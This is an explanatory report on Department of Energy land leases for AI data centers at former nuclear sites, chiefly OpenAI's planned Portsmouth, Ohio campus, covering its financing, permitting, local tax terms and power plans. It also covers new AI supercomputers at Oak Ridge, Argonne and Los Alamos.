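The Paducah plant in western Kentucky enriched uranium from the early 1950s until 2013. Its grounds cover about 3,555 acres, and DOE offered roughly 785 of them for development. Perkins Coie thought the site particularly attractive for energy-intensive projects because it has plenty of water and access to a large regional electricity market, and could support up to three gigawatts of generation.

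DOE announced the deal on July 29, 2026, six months after the deadline for proposals. The investment firm Brookfield is to develop and operate a 1.8-gigawatt campus for AI and other high-performance computing. NextEra Energy, a large power company, is to build and own two gigawatts of gas-fired generation and up to 2.6 gigawatts of battery storage at or near the campus, and to upgrade existing transmission lines. DOE's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026) puts the private investment at more than $100 billion, with about 8,000 construction jobs and 600 permanent ones. That is over $160 million for each permanent job, so the local economic benefit after construction would come largely from taxes and spending.

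Big Rivers Electric Power Corporation would supply electricity wholesale, and Jackson Purchase Energy Cooperative would sell it to the campus. When DOE announced the deal, Kentucky's utility regulator, the Public Service Commission, still had to approve the power agreement. In late August, a DOE spokesman said the Paducah lease still had to be completed and signed.

DOE expects construction to finish in 2031. Brookfield might open some buildings earlier, as developers of large campuses often do, but DOE gave no date for a first phase. DOE did not name an AI company that would use the computers, and neither did NNSA in its announcement for Savannah River. Both campuses would be large enough to train frontier models, but their operators could instead use them to serve existing models to customers or rent them out for other work.

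### Oak Ridge

Oak Ridge had the strongest connection to a laboratory. In September 2025, DOE offered two parcels there, one of 95 acres just west of Oak Ridge National Laboratory and one of 150 acres at the East Tennessee Technology Park, on the former grounds of the K-25 uranium-enrichment plant. Of the 150 acres, 83 belong to the Manhattan Project National Historical Park. The Tennessee Valley Authority, the federally owned utility, already had high-voltage lines serving the area.

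Darío Gil, DOE's under secretary for science, argued that the offer was "more than a ground lease" because it could let companies partner with the national laboratories, according to World Nuclear News' *Data centres and energy proposals sought for Savannah River*.

Companies submitted proposals for Oak Ridge before the December 1 deadline, but DOE is turning them down for now, the local environmental journalist Ben Pounds reported in August 2026 in *DOE dialing back data-center investment in Oak Ridge*. Ben Williams, a spokesman for DOE's cleanup office at Oak Ridge, told Pounds that the department would concentrate on completing the leases at Paducah and at Portsmouth, where OpenAI plans a campus. Williams gave no other reason. DOE has not ruled out a data center at Oak Ridge later and has not decided what else to do with the land.

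The laboratory is studying data centers anyway. In February 2026, it announced a Next Generation Data Centers Institute, whose staff work on topics including energy efficiency and cooling. DOE could still share that research with tenants in Kentucky or Ohio under a separate agreement, but the neighboring campus that Gil described will not exist for now.

### Idaho

Idaho was the first site to open for applications but has made the least progress. The Department of Energy (DOE) opened the process on September 8, 2025, with *Energy Department Seeks Proposals for AI Data Centers, Energy Projects*. It gave priority to about 44,000 acres, far more than at the other three sites combined. Part of this land had already been studied in detail because the reactor company NuScale had planned a power plant there before canceling it in November 2023, according to Exchange Monitor's *RadWaste & Materials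 Monitor Vol. 18 No. 34*. Initial applications were due on November 7, 2025, and DOE expected to announce its selections by December 19.

DOE does not appear to have announced a data-center deal for Idaho. When the Associated Press described the department's data-center deals in July 2026, it listed Paducah, Portsmouth and Savannah River but not Idaho. The latest news about DOE's plans for the state concerns a separate program for nuclear campuses. Erblat and Merzbach (2026) report in *Utah, Oklahoma, Tennessee chosen to host new nuclear campus* that DOE decided to move forward with possible hosts in those three states, and that Idaho officials were contacting the department about being left out.

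It is unclear why Idaho has stalled, or whether negotiations are going on privately. The terms may be part of the reason. A developer there has to find its own power, water rights and fiber in a high desert. The nuclear plants that DOE hoped to see would take years longer to build than a data center, so the land is worth little to a developer that needs a gigawatt of electricity soon.

### The dates against the 2027 target

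The table gives the latest known position at each site.

| Site | Land offered | Developer | Planned size | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Savannah River | 3,103 acres, with 250 to 450 likely to be leased | Amentum | 1 GW data center, about 2 GW of generation | Selected in July 2026 to negotiate a lease |
| Paducah | About 785 acres | Brookfield, with NextEra for power | 1.8 GW campus, 2 GW of gas generation, up to 2.6 GW of batteries | Lease not yet signed in August 2026; completion expected in 2031 |
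| Oak Ridge | 245 acres in two parcels | None | None | Proposals declined for now |
| Idaho | About 44,000 acres | None announced | None announced | Selections expected in December 2025; none apparently announced |

By DOE's own estimates, only the quickest projects could have met the 2027 target. Development and construction together take 18 months to three and a half years. If DOE had selected an Idaho developer on December 19, 2025 and the lease had taken no time to negotiate, the data center would have opened between June 2027 and June 2029.

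For Savannah River, the same calculation starts from July 2026. Even if the lease were signed immediately, the fastest schedule would end in January 2028, just after the deadline. Paducah's completion date is about four years after the deadline. DOE also missed the earlier goal of starting construction by the end of 2025, because it had not selected a developer at any of the four sites by then.

Some of the delay was probably inevitable, because a program that has to run a competition, negotiate a lease and arrange gigawatts of new power can hardly do it all in under three years. But DOE also used much of its time before the slower work of negotiating a lease and arranging power began. It took five months to go from the list of 16 sites to the first solicitation, and then more than seven months to choose among the Savannah River proposals, two steps that a company buying private land can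 skip.

### Why the deals moved away from the laboratories

In April 2025, most of the sites on DOE's list were laboratories. Three months later, DOE chose four sites, and the main attraction of two of them, Idaho and Oak Ridge, was a large research laboratory. By August 2026, the sites with named developers were Paducah, Portsmouth and Savannah River. All three once made nuclear material, and only Savannah River has a national laboratory.

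DOE's stated reasons for this are mainly land and local development. The department says Paducah already has transmission capacity, water infrastructure, fiber connections and available land. Energy Secretary Chris Wright also wants former DOE sites to bring jobs and tax revenue to their communities. The department now groups such projects under its American Energy Hubs program. Tim Walsh, head of its Office of Environmental Management, describes the aim as "to put federal land back to productive use".

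These reasons do not really explain why Paducah went ahead and Oak Ridge did not. Williams told Pounds that Oak Ridge, Portsmouth and Paducah all have the land, water, transmission capacity and transport routes that such projects need. Space for power plants is a more likely explanation. Judging by Argonne's proposal, a one-gigawatt data center can fit on 110 acres. But the developers at Paducah and Savannah River also plan about two gigawatts of generation each, and Oak Ridge had only 245 acres in two separate places. Former production sites also have fewer competing uses for their land, and their communities have been losing work since the plants closed.

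The move weakens one of DOE's original arguments for using its own land, made in April 2025, which was that companies could build next to its laboratories. At Paducah, a tenant gets a large site with good transmission lines and a federal landlord. Except for the federal landlord, a private owner of an old power station or factory could offer much the same.

### Objections over power, water and cost

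Federal land may also help developers by giving local governments less say. The administration is using it partly to "overcome growing local opposition" to data centers, according to the press summary in SEJ's *Trump Admin Is Repurposing Federal Land for A.I. Data Centers* (2026). Residents near a proposed data center often worry that it will raise their electricity bills, strain the grid and use scarce water. Building on federal land does not remove any of these effects.

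Opposition to data centers was growing around Oak Ridge when DOE declined the proposals. Pounds reported that Anderson and Roane counties, which the city of Oak Ridge straddles, were introducing two-year moratoriums on data centers. The Southern Alliance for Clean Energy, an environmental group based in Knoxville, wanted an 18-month nationwide pause so that governments could write rules on transparency, pollution, cost and risk. The county moratoriums do not apply within the city of Oak Ridge, which has its own planning and zoning rules. DOE did not cite the moratoriums as a reason for its decision, and they might not have stopped the proposed data centers.

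In Idaho, critics warned that some data centers on federal land will still connect to the grid, making it less reliable and raising costs for other residents, according to Daily Fly's *Federal Land in Idaho Considered for AI Data Center Project*. The article also cites an analysis by the research organization Frontier Group, which found that rising electricity demand, with data centers among the main causes of concern, had delayed or might delay the closure of at least 17 fossil-fuel generating units.

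Under President Trump's Ratepayer Protection Pledge, as DOE applies it, a new data center should come with its own power supply so that existing customers do not pay for it. At Savannah River, NNSA expects on-site generation to meet the project's needs without shifting costs to existing customers. At Paducah, DOE expects the project to lower customers' bills, because generation and storage capacity would exceed what the campus uses and the surplus could go to the regional grid.

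The surplus at Paducah may be small. Two gigawatts of gas generation is only 11 percent more than the campus's 1.8 gigawatts, and gas plants have to stop for maintenance. Batteries can help at hours of high demand, but they have to be charged first and lose some energy in the process. DOE also did not specify whether the 1.8 gigawatts includes cooling. If it covers only computing equipment, and cooling and other overhead add 20 percent, the campus would need about 2.16 gigawatts and would depend on the grid even with every gas generator running.

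The plan for Savannah River has a better margin, with about twice as much planned generation as the data center needs. It depends on how quickly Amentum can build the gas plants and whether the nuclear plants are ever built.

The Kentucky Public Service Commission's review probably matters more to local customers at Paducah than the pledge does. The commission has to approve the power agreement, and it can examine who pays for new lines, who supplies the campus when the gas plants are down, and what happens to equipment costs if Brookfield leaves early or uses less electricity than planned. The contracts need to settle these questions because a general promise to protect ratepayers does not.

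The pledge is also about electricity, so it does little to address the objections over water. Paducah has abundant water, so the problem may be manageable there. In Idaho, a data center would have to buy water rights from an existing holder, and a company spending billions of dollars could outbid most other buyers.

The projects also have supporters. Andy Barr, a Republican congressman from Kentucky, said that local and state officials strongly favored the Paducah investment and that he had lobbied Wright for it. Paducah lost its main industrial plant in 2013, so it has reasons to welcome 8,000 construction jobs. A county next to a thriving national laboratory may not share those reasons.

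## Portsmouth, Ohio: OpenAI's planned training campus on a former uranium site

The largest data-center project involving DOE land is at Portsmouth, which was not one of the four sites DOE chose in July 2025. The Portsmouth Gaseous Diffusion Plant, a couple of miles south of the village of Piketon in southern Ohio, enriched uranium for weapons and power reactors from the 1950s until 2001, and DOE is still cleaning it up. OpenAI plans to rent about 8 gigawatts of IT capacity on and around the site to train frontier models and serve its customers. DOE is leasing out some of the land, but most of the buildings will stand on private land.

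### How Portsmouth became the largest project

DOE listed Portsmouth as a possible site in April 2025. In November 2025 it approved a lease of 189 acres there for data centers, and a subsidiary of SB Energy took the lease in February 2026, according to Baxtel's trade database entry *SB Energy*. SB Energy develops power plants and data centers and belongs to the Japanese investment group SoftBank.

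The project also had money for power plants from Japan, which had agreed in a trade deal to invest $550 billion in the United States in return for lower tariffs. The Commerce Department awarded part of this money to gas plants at Portsmouth. On March 20, 2026, DOE and Commerce announced a partnership with SoftBank and the electric utility AEP Ohio to build 10 gigawatts of generation and a 10-gigawatt data center (Department of Energy, *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Ensure Affordable Energy*, 2026). DOE did not explain in its announcement how it had picked SB Energy, and no company had yet publicly agreed to rent the data center.

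OpenAI did so on August 17 in a joint announcement with SB Energy and the chipmaker Nvidia. OpenAI (2026) expects the first 800 megawatts in 2028 and the rest in stages through 2032.

Two cabinet secretaries broke ground at the site in March, but construction is only now starting. Forster (2026) reported in *Concerns about cultural sites lead to the downsizing of proposed locations*, for the local public broadcaster WOUB, that in mid-November SB Energy was beginning to grade a limited area and expected to start building the first phase before the end of the year.

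### Who owns, builds and rents each part

The table separates the parts of the project, which the announcements tend to run together.

| Part | Who owns or builds it | Who uses or pays for it |
|---|---|---|
| Land | DOE owns 189 leased acres; the rest is private land that SB Energy owns or has arranged to buy | SB Energy develops both |
| Data-center buildings | SB Energy builds, owns and operates them | OpenAI rents them |
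| Power plants | SB Energy and SoftBank build them | Japanese funding covers 9.2 gigawatts; SB Energy arranges the other 0.8 |
| Transmission lines | AEP Ohio builds them | SB Energy pays |
| Chips and networking | Nvidia is the only supplier | OpenAI uses them |

The planned campus would have a total electricity supply of 10 gigawatts, including 8 gigawatts for computing equipment. OpenAI's lease of 8 IT-gigawatts therefore covers the whole campus.

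SB Energy plans 17 buildings with a combined 8,024 megawatts of computing capacity, according to its registration statement, the document a company files with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) before selling shares to the public. *Beyond the PORTS Fence* (Salley, 2026) reports that the filing divides them into a group of nine with 4,248 megawatts and a group of eight with 3,776. That works out to 472 megawatts per building, about five times the combined power of DOE's three largest supercomputers.

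The nine buildings in the first group make up the "initial 4.25 IT-gigawatts" in the August announcement. Nvidia has agreed to back OpenAI's payments for them and has an option to do the same for the remaining 3.75 IT-gigawatts. OpenAI's leases already cover both groups. If Nvidia declines the option, OpenAI must find another guarantor, according to SiliconANGLE.

OpenAI and SB Energy (2026) say the lease runs for 20 years. Axios' *OpenAI announces massive data center in Ohio with Nvidia guarantee* gives 10 years, but the companies that signed the lease are more likely to be right. Baxtel describes 17 separate "triple-net" leases, one for each building, in which the tenant pays taxes, insurance and maintenance on top of the rent. OpenAI starts paying for capacity only when the capacity is ready to use.

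SB Energy's customers provide their own servers and chips, according to a summary of its filing by the investor-information service Quartr. The companies have not announced whether OpenAI will buy the Portsmouth chips itself or have someone else finance them, though the chips will probably cost more than everything else. NVIDIA estimates in *Securing the Infrastructure of Intelligence* that filling the first 4.25 IT-gigawatts would take about 1.5 million graphics processors and bring in $150 billion to $200 billion. The same buildings could go through several generations of chips over 20 years.

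### How much of the campus is on DOE land

In March, DOE planned for development to begin with a first phase on the 189 acres, according to its *Partnership Ensures Affordable Energy, Powers AI Future at Portsmouth Site* (2026). But SB Energy's application for help with federal permits, *Portsmouth Data Center*, describes a project on about 2,700 acres of adjacent private land. By those figures, DOE's parcel is less than 7 percent of the combined area. Salley reports that, according to SB Energy's registration statement, most of the buildings will not be on DOE property.

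SB Energy first asked Ohio for permission to disturb streams and wetlands on a private project area of just over 1,000 acres, then cut the area to less than 500. It told Forster that it still plans 10 gigawatts across "multiple standalone projects", not all of which are in that application. DOE calls its own parcel "Batch 1", which suggests that it may lease more land.

OpenAI's first buildings may not be on federal land. In August, the permit filings pointed to private parcels instead (Forster, 2026, *OpenAI announces plans to lease much of a proposed data center campus*).

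The campus's location affects oversight because DOE's influence over a tenant's AI work depends on the lease. DOE's tenant at Portsmouth is an SB Energy subsidiary rather than OpenAI. DOE could require SB Energy to pass conditions on to OpenAI, but the 189-acre lease gives it no obvious way to impose them on buildings outside the leased land.

### The gas plants and the power lines

The $33.3 billion of Japanese funding is for 9.2 gigawatts of gas-fired generation, or about $3.6 billion per gigawatt. SB Energy is starting with a project of up to 2 gigawatts. It hopes to begin construction in early 2027 and to start operating the plant in stages from the third quarter of 2028, according to Data Center Frontier's *PORTS-Pike Takes Shape as an 8-GW AI Infrastructure Model*. The plant first needs approval from the Ohio Power Siting Board, the state body responsible for large energy projects.

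The $4.2 billion of grid work includes a new substation in Pike County and about 50 miles of 765-kilovolt line, which carries power in bulk over long distances. The work also needs the board's approval. SB Energy has promised to pay the full cost so that AEP Ohio does not add it to other customers' bills.

OpenAI expects to run the first 800 megawatts largely on AEP's existing equipment. That makes 2028 a more believable date for the first computing, because only the later phases have to wait for the new gas plant and the long power line.

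Energy analysts doubted in May that a gas project of this size was viable, Gearino (2026) reported in *A Massive, Trump-Backed Power Plant May Be Too Big to Succeed* for Inside Climate News. One of their concerns was that gas prices have a history of sharp swings. Gas turbines are also scarce, and buyers can wait years for them. SB Energy says it has already ordered turbines from GE Vernova and will receive them in time for a 2028 opening, according to Inside Climate News' *The Coming Out Party for the Country's Largest Gas Power Plant*. That response covers the first plant and is weaker evidence about the other seven or so gigawatts.

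DOE expects the project to lower electricity bills in the region, partly because SB Energy has agreed to offer its excess generation to the grid. There may be little excess, because the data center at full size would need about 10 gigawatts, the planned power plants' maximum combined output. The new transmission lines could still help other customers, and there would be some spare power whenever OpenAI used less than its full capacity.

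The first gas plant, at 1.7 gigawatts, could emit more than 9 million tons of greenhouse gases a year, about as much as 1.9 million cars and trucks, according to Oil & Gas Watch's *Huge gas power plant and data center planned in southern Ohio* (2026). It could also release nearly 2,400 tons of pollutants that harm health, such as those that form smog and soot. If the full 9.2 gigawatts emitted greenhouse gases at the same rate, the total would be roughly 49 million tons a year, although actual emissions would depend on the mix of turbines and how often they ran.

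In their August announcements, the companies made promises about electricity bills and water but not about greenhouse gases. OpenAI will publish an annual report on the project's energy use, which would at least let outsiders estimate emissions. The carbon-capture condition in Biden's order no longer applies.

### What Nvidia has guaranteed

SB Energy has to spend tens of billions of dollars on buildings and power before OpenAI pays much rent. Its lenders and investors will want to know who pays if OpenAI can't. For the first nine buildings, Nvidia has agreed to cover certain losses, up to a total of $105 billion.

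Nvidia's guarantee applies if OpenAI fails to make required lease payments, or becomes insolvent and defaults on a lease, according to Data Center Frontier's account of Nvidia's SEC filing. The owner would then try to lease the building to someone else or sell it. If that brings in less than a guaranteed minimum value, Nvidia generally pays the difference. The minimum value covers data-center, power and transmission costs, according to The Energy Mag's *NVIDIA Discloses $105 Billion Liability Cap for 4.25 GW Ohio Data Center*.

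As an invented example, suppose the guaranteed minimum for one building is $10 billion, OpenAI stops paying, and the best new lease is worth $7 billion. Nvidia would pay the $3 billion difference. If the new lease were worth at least $10 billion, Nvidia would pay nothing. Nvidia could also take over the lease itself or help find the new tenant. OpenAI has agreed to repay whatever Nvidia spends, but that promise would be worth little if OpenAI were bankrupt.

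The $105 billion is Nvidia's guarantee, not an investment in the campus or the price of building it. Nvidia's direct investment is $1.5 billion for shares in SB Energy. The guarantee takes effect in phases as buildings enter service between 2028 and 2030, so it does not seem to protect anyone if SB Energy starts a building and never finishes it. Nvidia's exposure falls as OpenAI pays its rent.

Fortune (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal and CNBC, reports that Nvidia had considered a guarantee of roughly $250 billion. The smaller guarantee limits Nvidia's risk and leaves more risk with SB Energy, its lenders and whoever backs the other eight buildings.

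### Is the financing circular?

Critics worry that the companies in this deal depend too much on one another's money. Nvidia is investing in SB Energy, guaranteeing OpenAI's payments to SB Energy, and selling the chips that OpenAI will use. OpenAI and SoftBank announced in March that they would each put $500 million into SB Energy, and OpenAI has received warrants (rights to buy shares) worth $5.5 billion. "They're basically all bankrolling each other," the Columbia Business School economist Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh told Inside Climate News in July, before the companies signed the deal. Van Nieuwerburgh warned that the arrangement could be a "house of cards" unless revenue grew at a rate almost unprecedented for an American company.

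Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, replied that the financing is not circular because "OpenAI will pay the lease". Nvidia also argues that it could offer the site to other customers if OpenAI left, since so many companies already use its chips.

This is a good answer if OpenAI loses its customers to a competitor, because the competitor might well want the buildings and Nvidia might pay little or nothing. It is a poor answer if demand for AI computing falls generally, because OpenAI would then be most likely to default, other tenants would be hardest to find, and Nvidia's own chip sales would be falling just when it had to pay. OpenAI also plans to fund its commitments partly with capital from investors, so its ability to pay the lease depends on investors staying confident.

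SB Energy lists being "substantially dependent on OpenAI" as a risk in its filing, and its data centers were not yet earning revenue when it filed. In October, it was considering delaying its stock offering to December or later, according to The Information's *SB Energy Considers Waiting Until December or Later for an IPO*.

DOE has not guaranteed any of these payments, and SB Energy expects no federal financing for the data center. The government's main risk is that the project fails partway, which could leave DOE with a half-built campus on land it was trying to return to use.

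### FAST-41 and the environmental review

The project is in a federal permitting program called FAST-41, named after Title 41 of the Fixing America's Surface Transportation Act of 2015. The Permitting Council, the federal agency that runs the program, gets the agencies reviewing a project to agree on a timetable, posts the dates on a public dashboard and tracks the agencies' progress. FAST-41 does not waive environmental laws or guarantee a permit.

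SB Energy applied for FAST-41 coverage on the grounds that the project needs a review under the National Environmental Policy Act, involves more than $200 million of investment, and does not qualify for a shorter process. The Permitting Council accepted the project in June 2026 as the first in FAST-41's high-performance computing category. The council's *PORTS Technology Campus is Latest to Gain FAST-41 Coverage* (2026) describes it as a "frontier training AI data center".

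SB Energy sought FAST-41 help with only one permit, from the Army Corps of Engineers, to build over streams and wetlands on the private land. It did not seek help with any DOE permits. The Corps leads the review, and the Fish and Wildlife Service is looking at effects on protected bats. No agency is using FAST-41 to examine what OpenAI will train at the site or how it will secure the models.

The review has slipped by about a month from its earlier target of late December. In September SB Energy changed the project's boundaries to avoid a cultural site, and the Corps obtained more time to finish its environmental assessment and decide on the permit. SB Energy told Forster that it removed the parcels for several reasons, including their distance from the rest of the development, but did not describe the cultural site. By late November the agencies had completed two of their four processes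 and expected to finish the others by January 29, 2027, according to the Permitting Dashboard's *PORTS Technology Campus* (2026).

Even a permit issued in January would cover only part of the campus. The dashboard entry is for two data-center buildings on about 1,300 acres, but SB Energy plans to build 17.

Ohio's Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) is separately reviewing water quality. In July it found SB Energy's application incomplete and asked for more information on wetlands, endangered species and alternatives. It then scheduled a public meeting for November 4 on a plan that would affect 14 streams and 18 wetlands, according to *Ohio EPA to take public comment Nov. 4 on PORTS wetland permits* (Salley, 2026).

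Old contamination may be a harder problem. The former plant left underground plumes of trichloroethylene (TCE), an industrial solvent that can cause cancer. In *'Any pumping could pull the plumes off-site'*, Salley (2026) reported on November 27 that Ohio EPA had warned that pumping near the data-center site could pull those plumes off the federal reservation. OpenAI plans closed-loop cooling, which recirculates water instead of evaporating it, and expects to use about as much water as an office building once the system is full. This should reduce the need for pumping during operation, but builders sometimes have to pump groundwater out of excavations.

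Salley also reports that some of DOE's air monitors and six of its groundwater wells are now on the developer's land, and that DOE needs the developer's permission to keep them there. DOE is still responsible for the cleanup, so it would be odd for the department to lose access to the instruments that measure the contamination. A clause in a lease or sale agreement could easily guarantee that access.

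The Department of Energy's *Categorical Exclusion Determination Form*, signed on April 29, 2026, exempts the tenant's environmental site assessment on the department's own 189 acres from further review. This survey work must be completed before design and construction. The exclusion does not cover the data center itself.

### Pike County's proposed terms

Pike County is one of the poorest counties in Ohio and has high unemployment. Many families there have ties to the old uranium plant and want the site used again. More than 100 people came to SB Energy's open house about the gas plant in July, and there was no sign of organized opposition to it. Gina Doyle, who lives about three miles away and has campaigned over cancer risks from the uranium plant, told Inside Climate News that almost no one else nearby openly opposed the project.

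On November 18, the county commissioners approved a term sheet, a nonbinding outline of a deal. According to *Finalized at 1:30 a.m., approved the same day* (Salley, 2026), the commissioners first saw the whole document at the meeting where they voted on it. The county's lawyer told the audience, "There won't be any money until we sign the definitive agreement."

The main proposal would exempt each building from all real property tax for 15 years. In return, SB Energy would pay $5,411,764.71 a year for each operating building, according to the term sheet from Pike County (2026). With all 17 buildings operating, that comes to $92 million a year, or $1.38 billion over 15 years. Another $120 million in early payments, due between the signing of a final agreement and September 2029, brings the total to the advertised $1.5 billion.

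The early payments are due whether or not any building is operating, but the rest depend on how much SB Energy builds. With only two buildings running, the annual payment would be less than $11 million. The county would not collect $92 million in every year of the deal, because the buildings will open at different times. If the first opens in 2028 and the last in 2032, payments would be due on all 17 at once for about 11 years.

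The term sheet has several other payments:

- SB Energy would pay $300 million in three installments as it finances the first, third and fifth buildings, provided that a new county port authority exempts construction materials from sales tax.
- If Ohio exempts the data center from state sales tax, the county would still receive a guaranteed $100 million to $150 million a year at full size. The two sides have not settled the conditions for this.
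- A fund of up to $6 million would cover the county's own costs from the project.

The tax exemptions would not apply to the power plants, which could therefore become an important source of tax revenue. OpenAI and SB Energy have also each promised $40 million for community grants.

Whether this is a good deal for the county depends on how much property tax the buildings would otherwise owe and on what happens if AI demand falls. Commissioner Tony Montgomery said in July that the county had asked how to avoid being left with buildings it could not use for anything else. The payments tied to operating buildings do not solve that problem, since they would stop when the buildings closed and the county needed help. Negotiations were continuing on November 29, according to WKKJ's *Public Benefits Being Negotiated from Piketon-Area Massive Data Center Development* (2026).

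### What DOE receives

The clearest benefit to DOE is SB Energy's commitment to help pay for faster environmental cleanup at Portsmouth, which DOE would otherwise have to fund itself. In its March announcements, DOE did not state how much SB Energy will contribute or the rent for the 189 acres, so it is impossible to judge whether the government got a good price.

The project also gives DOE a new use for contaminated industrial land that is expensive to restore, and it supports the administration's energy and trade policies. DOE benefits from both, but neither provides computers for its scientists.

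The record shows no computing capacity reserved for the government. In March, DOE wrote that the data center "could have dedicated support of advanced research" in areas such as fusion, quantum computing and national security. The Permitting Council used similar wording in June. Neither agency said how much capacity researchers would get, at what price or when. The August announcements by OpenAI, Nvidia and SB Energy do not include a share of the capacity for federal researchers.

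OpenAI has since leased all the planned capacity, so a DOE laboratory would probably have to arrange any use of the campus with OpenAI. One percent of the planned 8 IT-gigawatts would be 80 megawatts, nearly as much power as DOE's three largest machines use together. DOE might have been able to ask for a share of that size when it negotiated its lease, but it had much less to bargain with after OpenAI and SB Energy signed their own leases, which are mostly for buildings on land that DOE does not own.

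## AI supercomputers at Argonne, Oak Ridge and Los Alamos

No developer has yet committed to reserving computing on leased land for DOE's researchers, so those researchers still depend on the laboratories' own machines. Since October 2025, DOE has announced six new supercomputers: Lux and Discovery at Oak Ridge, Equinox and Solstice at Argonne, and Mission and Vision at Los Alamos. DOE operates the machines at Oak Ridge and Los Alamos, but its role at Argonne is less clear. By December 2026, Lux was apparently the only one of the six in service.

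### The six machines

AMD supplies the processors for the two Oak Ridge machines, and Nvidia supplies them for the other four. Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE), which built Frontier, is also building the machines at Oak Ridge and Los Alamos. Nvidia is working with the cloud company Oracle at Argonne.

| Machine | Chips | Speed | Power | Main purpose | Planned date | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
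| Lux (Oak Ridge) | More than 4,000 AMD MI355X | 20 exaflops peak at 8 bits; 0.22 measured in double precision | About 8 MW (estimate) | AI, with some simulation | Early 2026 | Running since November |
| Discovery (Oak Ridge) | AMD MI430X, number not announced | Not announced | Not announced | Simulation and AI | 2028 | In development |
| Equinox (Argonne) | 10,000 Nvidia Blackwell | About 200 exaflops peak, probably at 4 bits | About 20 MW (estimate) | AI | First half of 2026 | Late; apparently not yet in service |
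| Solstice (Argonne) | 100,000 Nvidia, first Blackwell and later Vera Rubin | About 2,000 exaflops peak with Blackwell or 5,000 with Vera Rubin, probably at 4 bits | 200 MW in the Blackwell plan | Training and running large AI models | None announced | Planned |
| Mission (Los Alamos) | Nvidia Vera Rubin, number not announced | Not announced | Not announced | Classified weapons work | 2027–2028 | In development |
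| Vision (Los Alamos) | Nvidia Vera Rubin, number not announced | Not announced | Not announced | Unclassified research | 2027–2028 | In development |

### Oak Ridge: Lux and Discovery

Lux's quoted speed depends heavily on numerical precision. The Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility gives its theoretical peak as 40 exaflops at 4 bits, for running trained AI models, and 20 exaflops at 8 bits, for training them. At 64 bits (double precision), the peak is 0.317 exaflops. Lux reached 0.221 exaflops on the TOP500 test, about 70 percent of its double-precision peak and about an eighth of El Capitan's score.

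Each of Lux's chips has 288 gigabytes of fast memory. At 8 bits, a model needs one byte for each parameter, so a single chip could hold a model with about 250 billion parameters and have some memory left to run it. Training takes several times more memory, but Lux can spread that over thousands of chips.

Lux has two systems for scheduling work. Slurm, which is common on scientific supercomputers, puts jobs in a queue and runs each one when enough servers are free. Kubernetes, which comes from the cloud industry, keeps services running continuously, so a laboratory could use it to offer a language model that researchers can query at any time. The facility plans to shift servers between the two as demand changes.

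Lux also shares a storage system of more than 600 petabytes with Frontier. A team with time on both machines can run a simulation on Frontier and train an AI model on the results with Lux, without moving the data to another site.

Lux missed the early 2026 target that the Department of Energy (2025) set when it announced the project on October 27, 2025. Oak Ridge was still building the machine in July 2026, according to StorageReview's *AMD's Lux becomes the first Genesis Mission supercomputer*, and AMD expected funded projects to start in October. Lux entered the TOP500 list on November 16, and Amir (2026), in *AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer*, reported four days later that it was live.

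Discovery will succeed Frontier. HPE will build it on its Cray GX5000 platform, according to Channel Post MEA's *HPE to Build Next-generation Supercomputer “Discovery” and AI cluster “Lux”*. Oak Ridge expects delivery in 2028. AMD describes Discovery as a long-term machine for both simulation and AI, while Lux is meant to add AI capacity sooner.

### Argonne: Equinox and Solstice

DOE, Argonne, Nvidia and Oracle announced an agreement on two AI supercomputers, Equinox and Solstice, on October 28, 2025. Equinox was to have 10,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips and Solstice 100,000, which would make Solstice the largest AI machine at any DOE laboratory. Work on Equinox was to start immediately, according to the American Nuclear Society's *DOE, NNSA select partners for AI supercomputers* (2025). ITPro's *US Department of Energy’s supercomputer shopping spree continues with Solstice and Equinox*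 gave Equinox's delivery date as the first half of 2026.

Reports about Equinox's progress conflict. In May 2026, gentic.news reported that Equinox was "now being stood up", but in mid-2026, Argonne National Laboratory's *Next-Generation AI Systems* still described both machines as "in the planning stages". Argonne may have been slow to update its website. Equinox had probably not entered service by late November, because Amir described Lux as the first Genesis Mission supercomputer to go live.

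Solstice's design has changed too. At a conference in May, Energy Secretary Chris Wright described a 5,000-exaflop machine with 100,000 of Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips, the generation after Blackwell. The original figure was 2,200 exaflops for Equinox and Solstice combined.

Those numbers work out to 20 petaflops (0.02 exaflops) per Blackwell chip and 50 per Vera Rubin chip. Both are consistent with theoretical peaks at 4-bit precision, so they are not comparable with TOP500 scores, as HotHardware's *NVIDIA And Oracle Collaborate On Beastly 100K Blackwell GPU AI Supercomputer* cautioned. In May, gentic.news repeated a claim that Solstice would be five times as powerful as the whole TOP500 list, which relies on this invalid comparison.

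Nvidia announced three more machines for Argonne, named Tara, Minerva and Janus. Together with Equinox, Solstice and the two Los Alamos machines, they are the seven in the Tom's Hardware headline *Nvidia and partners to build seven AI supercomputers for the U.S. gov't*. Lockwood, the former DOE laboratory employee who criticized FASST, found no details about the three beyond a suggestion that Oracle would be involved.

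### Los Alamos: Mission and Vision

HPE will build both Los Alamos machines on the Vera Rubin platform, which combines Nvidia's Vera central processors with its Rubin graphics processors. NNSA (2026) expected a first server to arrive for testing in summer 2026 and the two systems to be fully deployed in 2027 and 2028.

Los Alamos has worked with Nvidia for years on Nvidia's central processors, explaining what the laboratory's programs need while the company can still change the design. NNSA calls this codesign. Galen Shipman, the laboratory's chief architect for these systems, emphasizes memory bandwidth, the rate at which a processor can fetch data from memory. Simulations often spend more time waiting for data than doing arithmetic, so a chip with a higher peak speed may not run them faster.

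### Estimating a machine's power

Companies usually publish the number of chips in a machine more readily than its power use. A rough estimate of IT power is the number of chips multiplied by the power used per chip, including each chip's share of the power for central processors, memory and networking.

Tom's Hardware describes Solstice, in its original form, as a 200-megawatt system with about 100,000 Blackwell chips:

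- Power per chip: 200,000 kilowatts ÷ 100,000 chips = 2 kilowatts
- Equinox: 10,000 chips × 2 kilowatts = 20,000 kilowatts, or 20 megawatts

The estimate for Equinox assumes that both machines use similar servers, that all the chips are busy, and that the 200 megawatts is IT power. If that figure also includes cooling and other overhead equal to 20 percent of IT power, Solstice's IT power would be 167 megawatts and Equinox's about 17. If Lux also uses 2 kilowatts per AMD chip, it would draw about 8 megawatts.

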